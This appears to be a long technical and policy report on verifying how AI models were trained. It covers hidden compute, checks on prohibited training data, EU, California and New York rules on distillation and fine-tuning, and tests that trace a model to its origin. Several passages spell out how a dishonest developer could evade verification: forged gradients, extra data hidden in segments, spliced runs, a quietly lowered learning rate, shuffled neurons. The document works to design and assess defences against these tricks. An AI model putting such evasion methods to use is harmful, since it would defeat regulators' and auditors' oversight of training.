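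Regulators can start with sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that national authorities collect several years of records from chip manufacturers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that owners declare. It also suggests looking for large sites from outside, since a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. A site with 1,000 chips would be much harder to spot. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might never find them. A training run small enough to use only such chips would escape the whole verification system.

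Workers may know about training compute that the records leave out. Baker and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, who could report undeclared hardware and false declarations. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and a hidden data center would also need builders, suppliers and maintenance workers. A government might still keep a training run secret by using a small, loyal group, and this would become easier as AI systems took over more of the engineering.

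Missing chips matter more when the threshold is lower. At 50% utilization, 1,000 chips as fast as those in the example could train on the hidden 8.8 trillion tokens in about 86 days. Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a developer could cross the EU threshold with hidden training too small for that system to catch. To cross the 10^26 threshold in California or New York, the same developer would have to hide about 24,000 chips for three months. Sales records, power use and staff would be much more likely to reveal 24,000 hidden chips than 1,000.

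## Checking that prohibited data was not used

A developer may have trained on copyrighted books it had no license for, on customers' private records, or on material that teaches dangerous skills, such as writing cyber exploits. To clear itself, it must show that it did not train on such data, so its record of the training data has to be complete as well as true.

The amount of prohibited data can also be tiny. A hundred million tokens is roughly a thousand books, but only 0.00067% of the 15 trillion tokens in the running example. Training on them takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 23 chip-hours on the chips in the compute accounting example. Even the honest developer in that example left 200,000 chip-hours unexplained. Compute records therefore can't reveal training on so little data, and the verifier needs evidence about the data itself.

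### Different data, same weights

A developer could replace the prohibited data in its transcript with harmless data that would have led to the same weights. This is possible because training data affect the weights only through the gradients. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts y as wx, and has a loss of (wx − y)². The gradient is 2x(wx − y). When w is 1, the example x = 1, y = 3 gives a gradient of −4, and so does x = 2, y = 3. A developer who trained on the first example could declare the second, and a verifier who repeated the step would get exactly the declared weight.

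Choi and colleagues call this a non-uniqueness attack and attribute versions of it to several 2022 papers. Thudi and colleagues generated new data whose gradients move the weights in a chosen direction, and Kong and colleagues forged data that lead from one chosen checkpoint to the next.

The same trick threatens promises to delete data. In machine unlearning, a developer removes the influence of certain records from a model it has already trained. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines forgery as a game that the developer wins by finding a batch d′ without the deleted records that can stand in for a batch d with them:

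‖gradient(w, d) − gradient(w, d′)‖ < ε

The two batches don't have to be the same size. If the developer succeeds, it can keep the old model and present a training history in which the deleted records never appeared.

How serious this is depends on how small ε has to be. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries don't match the original gradients closely enough to fool a careful verifier. In theory, infinitely many batches may have the same gradient if the examples can contain any real numbers, as in the one-weight model. Real data are more restricted. Text, for example, consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The paper still calls for more research into successful forgeries. Its finding is most reassuring when the verifier can repeat training exactly, because a loose tolerance for rounding errors could also let through forged gradients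 that nearly match.

### Calculating the order from the data

The two examples above are interchangeable only when w is 1. When w is 0, their gradients are −6 and −12. A forger therefore needs to know what the weights will be when each piece of data comes up, and Choi and colleagues designed their defense to prevent this. The developer has to calculate the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

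Here H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, and ∘ means joining the pieces end to end. The developer picks r, a 32-bit random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Two public generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The verifier can recalculate all of this from the hashes of the data points.

The forger needs to know the order of the data to choose it, but now learns the order only after choosing all the data. Any later change to the data reshuffles all of it.

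The verifier also has to check that the developer followed this order. It samples texts from a segment and counts how many the model memorized more strongly during that segment than it memorized the median training text. If the developer used an unrelated order, each text has a 50% chance of being above the median. If 65 out of 100 are above it, an unrelated order would produce a result at least that high only about 0.2% of the time. The test can identify the segment in which a text was used but not the exact step, so the developer must save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

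Choi and colleagues argue that a dataset that passes is the only one anybody could feasibly find that would lead to these checkpoints in honest training. The seed makes it hard to replace the declared data, but a developer could still follow the declared order and add batches from a second dataset along the way.

Choi and colleagues' protocol can also handle data that arrives in installments. The developer calculates a new seed for each installment, and each installment must be large enough that nobody could try all the possible orders of its data. The defense still fails for reinforcement learning, because the answers in each batch come from the current weights. The developer already knows those weights when it records the data, which is what a forger needs to know. The protocol therefore can't rule out prohibited material at this stage of training.

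### Data added to the declared run

Choi and colleagues tested data additions on their GPT-2 model, whose training data was split into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. In each test, they chose the 1st, 10th or 18th segment and added either 50% more web text from the declared source or 5% more data from GitHub, a site for computer code. They repeated each test with four random seeds.

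The memorization test on 1% of the declared text missed even the 50% addition, because it only checks whether the model trained on the declared text, which it had. But the weights moved unusually far in the altered segments compared with neighboring ones. The verifier can then repeat those segments to confirm the addition.

The GitHub addition was a tenth the size of the web text but still caused a visible jump, because unfamiliar data change the weights more. Novels hidden among other novels would probably cause a smaller jump than code hidden among web pages.

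| Addition | Share of the affected segment | Share of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Web text in Choi and colleagues' test (about 246 million tokens) | 50% | 2.8% |
| GitHub data in the same test (about 25 million tokens) | 5% | 0.28% |
| 100 million tokens in one of the running example's 1,000 segments | 0.67% | 0.00067% |
| 100 million tokens spread over all 1,000 segments | 0.00067% | 0.00067% |

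The additions in the last two rows are much smaller, relative to the segment, than any Choi and colleagues tried. They say their defenses would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments. A developer could also disguise larger additions. It could leave out as much declared text as it adds, so that the weights move about as far as usual. The test for skipped data can catch this, but the smallest omission Choi and colleagues tried was 5%. The developer could also secretly lower the learning rate for a while, which makes the weights move less. Choi and colleagues leave that possibility to future work.

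Exact repetition, which Gensyn achieved for OPEN-1B, would reveal even one extra batch if the verifier repeated the right segment, because honest repetition would always give identical bits. The developer would then do better to put all 100 million tokens in one segment than to spread them out. A verifier who repeats 20 of the 1,000 segments has a 2% chance of picking it. If the developer keeps its gain after being caught, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the gain to deter it.

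A developer can also hide data by training on it in a separate run and joining the two training histories. Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join. The model also showed no trace of the text declared before the join, although a model normally retains some memory of earlier segments. Inventing intermediate checkpoints to smooth out the jump didn't work either, because those checkpoints hadn't memorized the text they were supposedly trained on.

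### Testing the finished model

An author or a bank that suspects a developer of training on their data usually has no transcript, but may be able to query the model. Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behavior whether a text or record was in its training data. A simple version checks whether the model's loss on the text or record is suspiciously low.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argues that a membership inference test should be judged by how many real training examples it finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or less, rather than by its average accuracy. Most earlier methods did badly by this measure. The paper's method was ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates.

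Even a test with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the records it flags. Suppose a bank tests 100,000 records, of which the developer used 100. A test that finds half of the used records and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 50 records correctly and 999 wrongly. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would still flag about 100 wrongly, or two-thirds of all the records it flagged. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes an addition to existing tests that limits the proportion of wrong flags on average. This can help a bank decide whether to investigate, but an average over many records doesn't show whether the developer used any particular one.

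*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the tests also often flag examples that merely resemble a training example. It describes an auditor who takes such a result to court, where the accused developer shows the judge how often the test wrongly flags similar examples. The paper argues that current tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorized, but not which of them it trained on. This matters because a license or a privacy law usually protects a particular record.

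*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that to convince a judge, an accuser must show that a membership inference test would rarely give a positive result for an innocent developer. That depends on how the model would have behaved without the disputed text. Sharma's master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), notes that finding this out would require training a second model without that text, which an outsider who doesn't know the rest of the training data can't feasibly do. Sharma raises the same objection to a 2024 method by Maini and colleagues that combines scores from a whole dataset. That method can also give a wrong result if the suspect texts and the comparison texts differ for reasons unrelated to training.

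The 2024 paper identifies three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem:

- **Random canaries.** The owner makes up, say, 1,000 random strings, publishes one of them with its work and keeps the other 999 secret. If the model never trained on the published string, that string is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it has the lowest loss is therefore 1 in 1,000.
- **Watermarked data.** The owner publishes a version of the work with a randomly chosen hidden pattern, and the same reasoning applies.
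- **Data extraction.** The owner gets the model to reproduce the text itself, which is stronger evidence than a low loss.

The first two methods work only if the owner prepared the data before the developer collected them. Sharma points out that they don't help a bank whose unmarked records have already been stolen.

All this evidence can incriminate a developer but can't clear one, because a model may have been trained on a text without retaining a detectable amount of it. An unremarkable loss on a text therefore doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data.

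### Comparing datasets in private

To check that a developer didn't train on prohibited records, an auditor could compare its training data with a list of those records. But the developer doesn't want to reveal its data, and the owner of the records may not be allowed to share them. Sharma describes a bank that licenses customer data to a financial technology company and later suspects it of training on records it had no right to use. Under EU data protection law, the bank is expected to account for what happens to the records, but giving them to an auditor could itself break the law.

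Sharma's protocol lets the auditor learn which training records are on the bank's list without seeing any of them:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its records before training starts.
2. The company publishes a commitment to its training data and, after training, a zero-knowledge proof that each update followed from those data.
3. For each of the company's committed records, the bank supplies a proof that the record is on its list or a proof that it isn't.
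4. The auditor checks both sets of proofs against the public commitments.

A claim that prohibited data was not used requires proof that records are *not* on a list. On its own, a zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't show where the data came from, so it would be just as valid for stolen data.

Sharma tested the protocol with 4,096 training records, of which between 5% and 100% came from the bank. The auditor identified all of the bank's records and cleared all the others. However, Sharma did not try to submit false proofs, so the experiment shows only that honest proofs pass.

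The protocol has a serious gap because the company makes one commitment for the training proof and another for the comparison, and nothing ensures that both contain the same data. The company could train on stolen records and submit a clean dataset for comparison. Sharma outlines a cryptographic check that would link the two commitments and calls it the top priority for future work.

The comparison also seems to work only for exact copies. The protocol looks up each record using a key calculated from its contents, so a company that rounded one income figure would get a different key and avoid a match. Paraphrasing a book could work the same way.

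Proving how a model was trained limits the scale more than checking records against the list does. Sharma's system handles only two simple kinds of model, linear and logistic regression. For 30,000 records with 23 features each, Sharma estimates about six minutes of proving per update, or ten hours for 100 updates. Checking a record that isn't on the list takes the auditor about 11.5 milliseconds. If the 15 trillion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, checking all 15 billion documents would take 1,000 processors about two days. That is feasible, but it would show little without a proof that these documents were all the training data.

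### Proofs of training on approved data

Such a proof may be closer for fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves the final model came from a public model through declared updates on committed data. The developer commits to a manifest that lists the data sources, their licenses, the processing steps and how much of the data may come from each source. A verifiable sampling procedure selects the batches, so the developer can't pick them by hand. The system then combines the proofs for the individual updates into one proof for the whole job.

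To establish that no prohibited data was used, the verifier checks that every update used approved data and that these updates account for the entire difference between the public model and the final one. It doesn't have to search for everything prohibited. An extra batch, however small, would leave a difference that the updates in the proof don't account for.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving each update took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds in fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added weights. At that speed, proving 1,000 updates would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and the verifier can check it in under 0.2 seconds. The simplified arithmetic raised perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%. They also report no quota violations. These are their own measurements, and pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model is a far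 larger job than this fine-tuning.

The proof covers only the fine-tuning. If the public model had already been trained on pirated books, the fine-tuned model would inherit their influence and still pass. The manifest's labels may also be false, so someone still has to check that a book has the license listed for it.

### The EU's public summary

The law currently requires much less than this. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and sets different levels of detail for different sources.

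| Source | What the provider has to publish |
|---|---|
| All text together | One of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | The name of each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
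| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the provider collected | The crawlers and dates, a description of the content, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the provider used any, and which services it came from |
| Data written by other AI models | The names of models on the market, and information about any others |

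Smaller companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must also describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The summary is a declaration that the Commission asks providers to make in good faith. The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but according to the notice, it will not check whether the provider used specific content. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries. Those providers don't have to retrain a model or make it unlearn data if that isn't possible, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025).

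A truthful summary can also omit a lot. The developer in the running example would tick "over 10 trillion" whether it used 15 trillion tokens or 30 trillion. If 9 trillion of its tokens came from public datasets, it would have to name only those with more than 270 billion tokens, which is 2,700 times the size of the prohibited collection. If the prohibited 100 million tokens came from a website outside the top 10%, the developer could leave that website off the list and still fill in the template correctly. For these websites, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

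## Checking whether a model was derived from another model

A developer can also build on someone else's model and present the result as original. Unlike a thief who claims a stolen model, this developer did some training, and its record of that training can be entirely accurate, so every segment will match when the verifier repeats it. The record is misleading because it leaves out the earlier model that supplied the starting weights or some of the training text.

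These two cases need different tests. A verifier can look for inherited weights at the start of the transcript, and they can also leave traces in the finished weights. In distillation, the new model (the student) can start from properly random weights, and the text written by the older model (the teacher) is in the training data like any other text.

### Undeclared starting weights

Suppose a company downloads the 70-billion-parameter model from the running example, trains it on another 10 trillion tokens and announces the result as a new model trained from scratch on those tokens. The company declares 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is what its own training took. But training the downloaded model had already taken 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is 1.05 × 10^25, slightly above the EU threshold.

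A verifier with a full transcript can use the methods described earlier to check whether the starting weights are random. To pass, the company would need a false history leading from random weights to the downloaded ones. If the original developer had published its whole training record, as Gensyn did for OPEN-1B, the company could submit that record as the first part of its own. The compute total would then be correct, so a regulator enforcing a compute threshold would be little affected. An investor would still be misled about who did the work.

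The earlier model can also be smaller than the new one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes model expansion, in which a developer uses the weights of a small trained model to fill part of a larger one. The reported compute savings range from 20% to 76%, depending on the method. In one comparison, training the small model took 1% of the total compute, but the larger model then needed about half as much compute as usual to reach the same performance. If the developer hid the small model, adding its compute would raise the total by about 1%, and the total would still be a poor guide to how capable the larger model is.

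### Training on another model's outputs

Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A student model with 33 billion parameters starts from random weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer used the teacher to generate 2 trillion tokens of text for the student and kept the better half.

The student's transcript lists random starting weights, 10 trillion tokens of text and the checkpoints that follow from them, but it doesn't record who wrote the text. A verifier who reruns segments of the training will find nothing wrong, and will correctly calculate that the training used a fifth of the EU's compute threshold.

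The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify which compute developers have to count. If the teacher's text isn't public, the developer has to count the compute used to generate it, including the half of the text it discarded. At about two operations per parameter for each token, this comes to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the text is public, the developer doesn't have to count that compute, because the text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. In both cases, the developer can leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

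| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above the EU threshold of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and the writing of the teacher's text | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3.36 × 10^25 | Yes |

The compute used to generate the teacher's text would by itself bring the total up to the threshold only if the teacher generated about 10 trillion tokens, as many as the student's whole dataset contains. For most distilled models of this size, classification as a systemic-risk model therefore depends on whether the law also counts the compute used to train the teacher.

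An EU developer that conceals the teacher model may still break the law, regardless of the compute total. The public summary of training content must name any model on the market that generated training data, so omitting the teacher would make the summary false.

### The one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines do count the earlier training when a model inherits another model's weights. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, but the Commission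 will base its enforcement on them.

A third of the compute in the running example is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train on 5 trillion tokens. The company that added 10 trillion tokens would become a provider, while one that added 4 trillion wouldn't. A new provider has to document only its modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission assumes the modified one does too, and the company has to notify the Commission.

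When the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. In the running example, the second figure would reduce the limit from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion. Not knowing the original's compute usually makes the rule stricter, so a company would rarely benefit from avoiding the question.

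Whether a company gains by hiding the original model depends on how much compute the original and the modification took. Suppose the original took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the modification 6 × 10^24, or 40% as much. An honest company would have to accept the duties for systemic risk. If it claimed to have trained from scratch, it would appear well below the threshold. But a company that used only 1% of the original's compute has a legal reason to be honest, because a light modification doesn't make it a provider.

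The Commission set the limit this high because it doesn't think every modification should create a new provider, and because it expects a model to change significantly at this point, in ways the original provider couldn't have foreseen. It uses a fraction because the same amount of additional data takes more compute on a larger model. It says few modifications may currently pass the limit.

When a provider develops its own model further, the Commission treats everything after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends, so it might treat a student as a continuation of the same company's teacher. That would be hard to reconcile with the rule that leaves out the teacher's training. The company may also have duties for the teacher, even if it never releases it, because the guidelines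 cover models used in internal processes that are essential to a product. Generating the training data for a commercial student might count as such a process, but that will be uncertain until the Commission or a court decides.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model," in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. This is clear enough when one company does all the training, but less clear when the company downloaded the original model, because the law applies to a developer that has used, or intends to use, as much compute as the threshold requires. If a company adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a downloaded model trained with 9 × 10^25, the resulting model is above the threshold of 10^26, but the company itself has used only a fifth of the threshold amount.

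Lawfare points out that companies such as Cursor and Harvey could avoid the law by fine-tuning open-weight models, which anyone can download, if the compute used to train the original model isn't added to the compute used for fine-tuning. Counting both could extend the law to any company that fine-tunes a frontier model for its own business. Lawfare suggests counting both but applying the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google but not Airbnb. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend such a change to the legislature.

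New York adopted a rule on distillation and then dropped it. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, if the distilled model's own compute cost was more than $5 million.

The distillation clause applied only when a developer used a larger model, or its output, to help train a smaller one with similar capabilities through supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of correct answers. The developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would therefore have had no duties under the act, while the rival might have had duties for its own distilled models. The student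 in the example would not have been covered in any case, because its teacher used less than 10^26 operations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that the amended version removed the distillation clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, but it doesn't have to name earlier models or teachers. From January 2027, a developer in New York could therefore publish a complete report on a distilled frontier model without mentioning its teacher.

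### Whether to count the teacher

Governments use compute thresholds because training compute roughly indicates what a model can do. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that distillation weakens this connection. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones while using 60% less compute. They also cite Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In the case they call "incognito," a developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold.

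To close the gap, they propose either regulating a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold or lowering the threshold to account for the compute that distillation saves. They estimate that this would mean dividing the threshold by up to about 10. Either rule would cover the student in the example under EU law, because its teacher is above 10^25 and the student is above the reduced threshold of 10^24. If the threshold were 10^26, neither rule would cover it, because the teacher is below that and the student is below the reduced threshold of 10^25.

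The second proposal depends heavily on the factor of 10. If distillation reduces the compute needed by 60%, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP is comparable to an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. If it reduces the compute by 90%, the student is comparable to a model trained with 2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. The first proposal avoids this problem, but it requires the regulator to know which model was the teacher.

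They also propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They get this figure from a published scaling law, in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They treat a 2% reduction in loss as the smallest reliable sign of improvement:

required compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

By the same formula, increasing compute by a third, as in the Commission's rule, would reduce the loss by about 4.2%. Their proposal was for a US executive order that the government has since rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025).

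Other work from early 2025 raises the same concern about distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out the teacher's training. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) list distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete. The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, still left out the teacher's training.

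There are practical reasons for narrower rules. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves say that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and that by the end of 2024 the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. No regulator could follow them all. A rule that counted every teacher's compute in full would also need to set a minimum amount of text from the teacher. Otherwise, a student trained on a few million tokens from the teacher in the example would inherit all 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This could happen without the developer knowing, since the web contains a lot of text written by AI models.

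Politics also helped narrow the American laws. California's legislators responded to opposition by excluding models below the compute threshold. Hochul objected that the first RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was objecting to the whole bill, so this doesn't show that she thought a distillation clause was wrong in principle.

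### Comparing the weights

If the verifier has no transcript but has the weights of both models, it can compare them directly. Two unrelated lists of 70 billion random numbers would typically have a correlation of about 1/√(7 × 10^10), or 0.000004, while the correlation between a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy is nearly 1. If the copy was trained on trillions more tokens, the correlation could be much lower. The verifier then needs to know how high the correlation between unrelated models could be by chance, and the figure for random numbers may not apply because trained weights aren't purely random.

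The symmetry of neurons offers a way to calculate this. As discussed earlier, training from an ordinary random start is equally likely to end with the neurons of a layer in any order. If two models are unrelated, shuffling the neurons of one shouldn't systematically make them less similar. The verifier can therefore do the following:

1. Measure the similarity of the same layer in both models.
2. Shuffle the neurons of one model at random, along with their connections, and measure again. Repeat this many times.
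3. Calculate p = (1 + shuffles at least as similar as the original order) / (1 + total shuffles).

If none of 999 shuffles produces as much similarity as the original order, the p-value is 0.001. Unrelated models would produce a p-value this low at most once in 1,000 tests, even if both developers used the same training data, so a shared origin is the likely explanation.

A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high if the verifier doesn't know which original to suspect. Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, so comparing a suspect with all of them would produce about 1,000 false matches. To keep the chance of any false match to 1%, the verifier needs a rate of 1 in 100 million for each comparison. It can achieve this by testing several layers. If the order of neurons in each layer is independent of the order in the others, requiring a match in three layers,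 each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, gives a combined rate of 1 in a billion.

A dishonest developer could shuffle the neurons itself, which would make a copy look unrelated in this test. To counter this, the verifier can match each neuron in one model to the most similar neuron in the other, once using the incoming connections and once using the outgoing ones. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two unrelated matchings would agree on one neuron on average, while for a close copy they would agree on nearly all. With this change, the test no longer has an exact error rate, because independently trained models can learn some of the same features. The verifier should therefore also try it on models it knows are unrelated.

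Comparing weights can establish that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both came from a third. A dated commitment can help answer those questions. The verifier also needs a copy of the original model, so it can't link a model to one that the developer never released. These tests don't detect distillation either. A student model trained from its own random initialization appears unrelated to its teacher, even if the teacher generated all of its training data.

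### Comparing the answers

For distillation, the verifier has to look at what the models say. A behavioral comparison starts with questions that have many reasonable answers, and measures how often the suspect gives the same answer as the supposed teacher. Suppose unrelated models pick the same next word as the teacher for 40% of 1,000 unfinished sentences, and the suspect does so for 48%. If the sentences are independent, the standard deviation is

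√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The suspect's 48% agreement with the teacher is more than five standard deviations above the 40% average for unrelated models, which would happen by chance about once in 8 million tests. But this calculation assumes that the true rate is 40% for every unrelated model. If some honest models agree with the teacher 35% of the time and others 47%, because of differences in their training data, then 48% is hardly suspicious. The verifier therefore has to test many unrelated models, preferably ones trained on similar data, and the error rate it reports is only as reliable as its choice of models. Dataset inference has the advantage of using the owner's private data, but it was less effective on some models trained only on the answers of the owner's model.

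A provider can make the evidence of derivation much stronger by watermarking its model's text in advance. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) includes statistical watermarks among the existing defenses. In one simple design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each point in the text, and the model slightly favors one half. Another model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. An unrelated model should choose from the favored half about 50% of the time. The probability that it would do so for at least 5,300 out of 10,000 words, six standard deviations above the expected 5,000, is about one in a billion. Because the provider chose the key at random, the verifier can calculate this probability without guessing how an unrelated model would behave, although repeated phrases can make the calculation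 less reliable.

Even a clear watermark doesn't prove that the student's developer queried the teacher. Users publish a lot of AI-generated text, and a developer that collects web pages will collect some of it. The strength of the signal may help, since a student trained on a trillion of the teacher's tokens should show it more clearly than one trained on a few million by accident. The verifier would still need experiments to tell the two apart.

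Watermarks also don't help against a developer that distills its own unreleased teacher, because it has no reason to mark the text. Compute accounting is a better test for this case. On the chips in the earlier example, training the teacher would take about 16.7 million chip-hours, almost two months' work for the whole 12,000-chip data center. A developer that left the teacher out of its accounts would struggle to explain so large a gap. If the teacher belongs to another company, though, the student's developer never used those chip-hours, so its own accounts will show no gap.

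### Accusations between laboratories

Libon and colleagues cite public complaints about distillation from 2026, in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI objected to competitors or others using model outputs without permission. The most specific one they describe is OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek automated its access to OpenAI's models and disguised the source of its queries to avoid detection. This is a competitor's accusation, and it concerns how DeepSeek obtained the outputs. A court would also need to know whether DeepSeek trained a particular model on them.

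Some providers have made their outputs less useful for training. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, show users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Others have proposed altering the outputs. Libon and colleagues tested one such method and found that even simple cleaning of the collected text restored much of the student model's accuracy. They warn that these defenses could give policymakers, legal teams and owners of intellectual property a false sense of security. Even if a provider made its model difficult to distill, that doesn't show that a rival didn't distill it.

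The provider's own logs may be the best evidence. Suppose each account can obtain 10 million tokens a day. Collecting a trillion tokens would take 100,000 account-days, so the provider would probably notice a large group of accounts behaving alike. Collecting 100 million tokens for a narrow skill would take one account ten days, which looks like normal use. The logs show what the provider sent to each account, but not what the recipient did with it.

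To make that connection, a neutral auditor could compare the logs with the accused company's training data. Sharma's protocol for finding a bank's records in a dataset suggests how to do this without either side revealing its text to the other. The provider would commit to its logged outputs, and the accused company to its training data. As with the bank's records, though, the company could avoid a match by rewriting the text or leaving it out of the data it commits to.

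## Testing one protocol against all five goals

A verifier often has several questions about the same model, and a protocol that answered one would ideally answer the others. The test is whether an honest developer and one who tells the lie in question could submit exactly the same evidence. If they could, the verifier has to treat them alike and will catch the liar no more often than it wrongly accuses the honest developer.

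The table applies this test to five kinds of protocol. Each cell lists what the verifier learns, what it still doesn't know, and what it has to assume.

| Protocol | Who trained the model? | Did the claimed work take place? | Did the developer hide compute? | Did it use prohibited data? | Did it build on another model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled re-execution | The repeated steps fit the declared history. Open: whose history it is. Assumes the claimant neither stole the record nor found a cheap way to forge it. | Few segments are false. Open: small omissions. Assumes random picks after the commitment, and that false segments fail when repeated. | Most segments contain no large additions. Open: other runs. Assumes a separate check that the starting weights are random. | Large additions to many segments would show. Open: small additions, or a few segments. Assumes a tight tolerance.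 | The repeated steps fit a path from the declared start. Open: who wrote the text. Assumes a separate check of the starting weights. |
| Combined protocol of Choi and colleagues | The declared data fit the weights. Open: who did the training. Assumes the claimant didn't steal the transcript. | Little declared text is missing from any segment. Open: reinforcement learning. Assumes the developer skipped text at random. | The declared run has no large additions. Open: other runs. Assumes a truthful learning rate. | No addition was big or unusual enough to move the weights noticeably. Open: smaller ones. Assumes a truthful learning rate. | The run began from fresh weights. Open: who wrote the text. Assumes nobody can find a seed that gives a convenient start. |
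| Zero-knowledge proof of training | These data and settings produce these weights. Open: who used them first. Assumes the claimant didn't steal them. | Every step in the proof is correct. Open: steps outside it. Assumes the proof covers the whole run. | The declared run needs a known amount of compute. Open: other runs. Assumes the proof begins with random weights. | The steps used only the committed data. Open: what those data are. Assumes the proof covers every update. | The declared start leads to the final weights. Open: who wrote the text. Assumes the proof includes the random draw of the starting weights. |
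| Trajectory matching | One rival record fits realistic data best. Open: whether any is genuine. Assumes the real trainer is among the claimants and forgers spend less than training costs. | Nothing firm from one record. Open: how much training took place. A verdict would need a minimum score, which nobody has set. | Nothing. Open: all compute, because the score doesn't count operations. No assumption about the forger helps. | Nothing. Open: where the data came from. No assumption about the forger helps. | The record starts from random weights or from a model with its own record. Open: who made the training data. Assumes the earlier record is genuine. |
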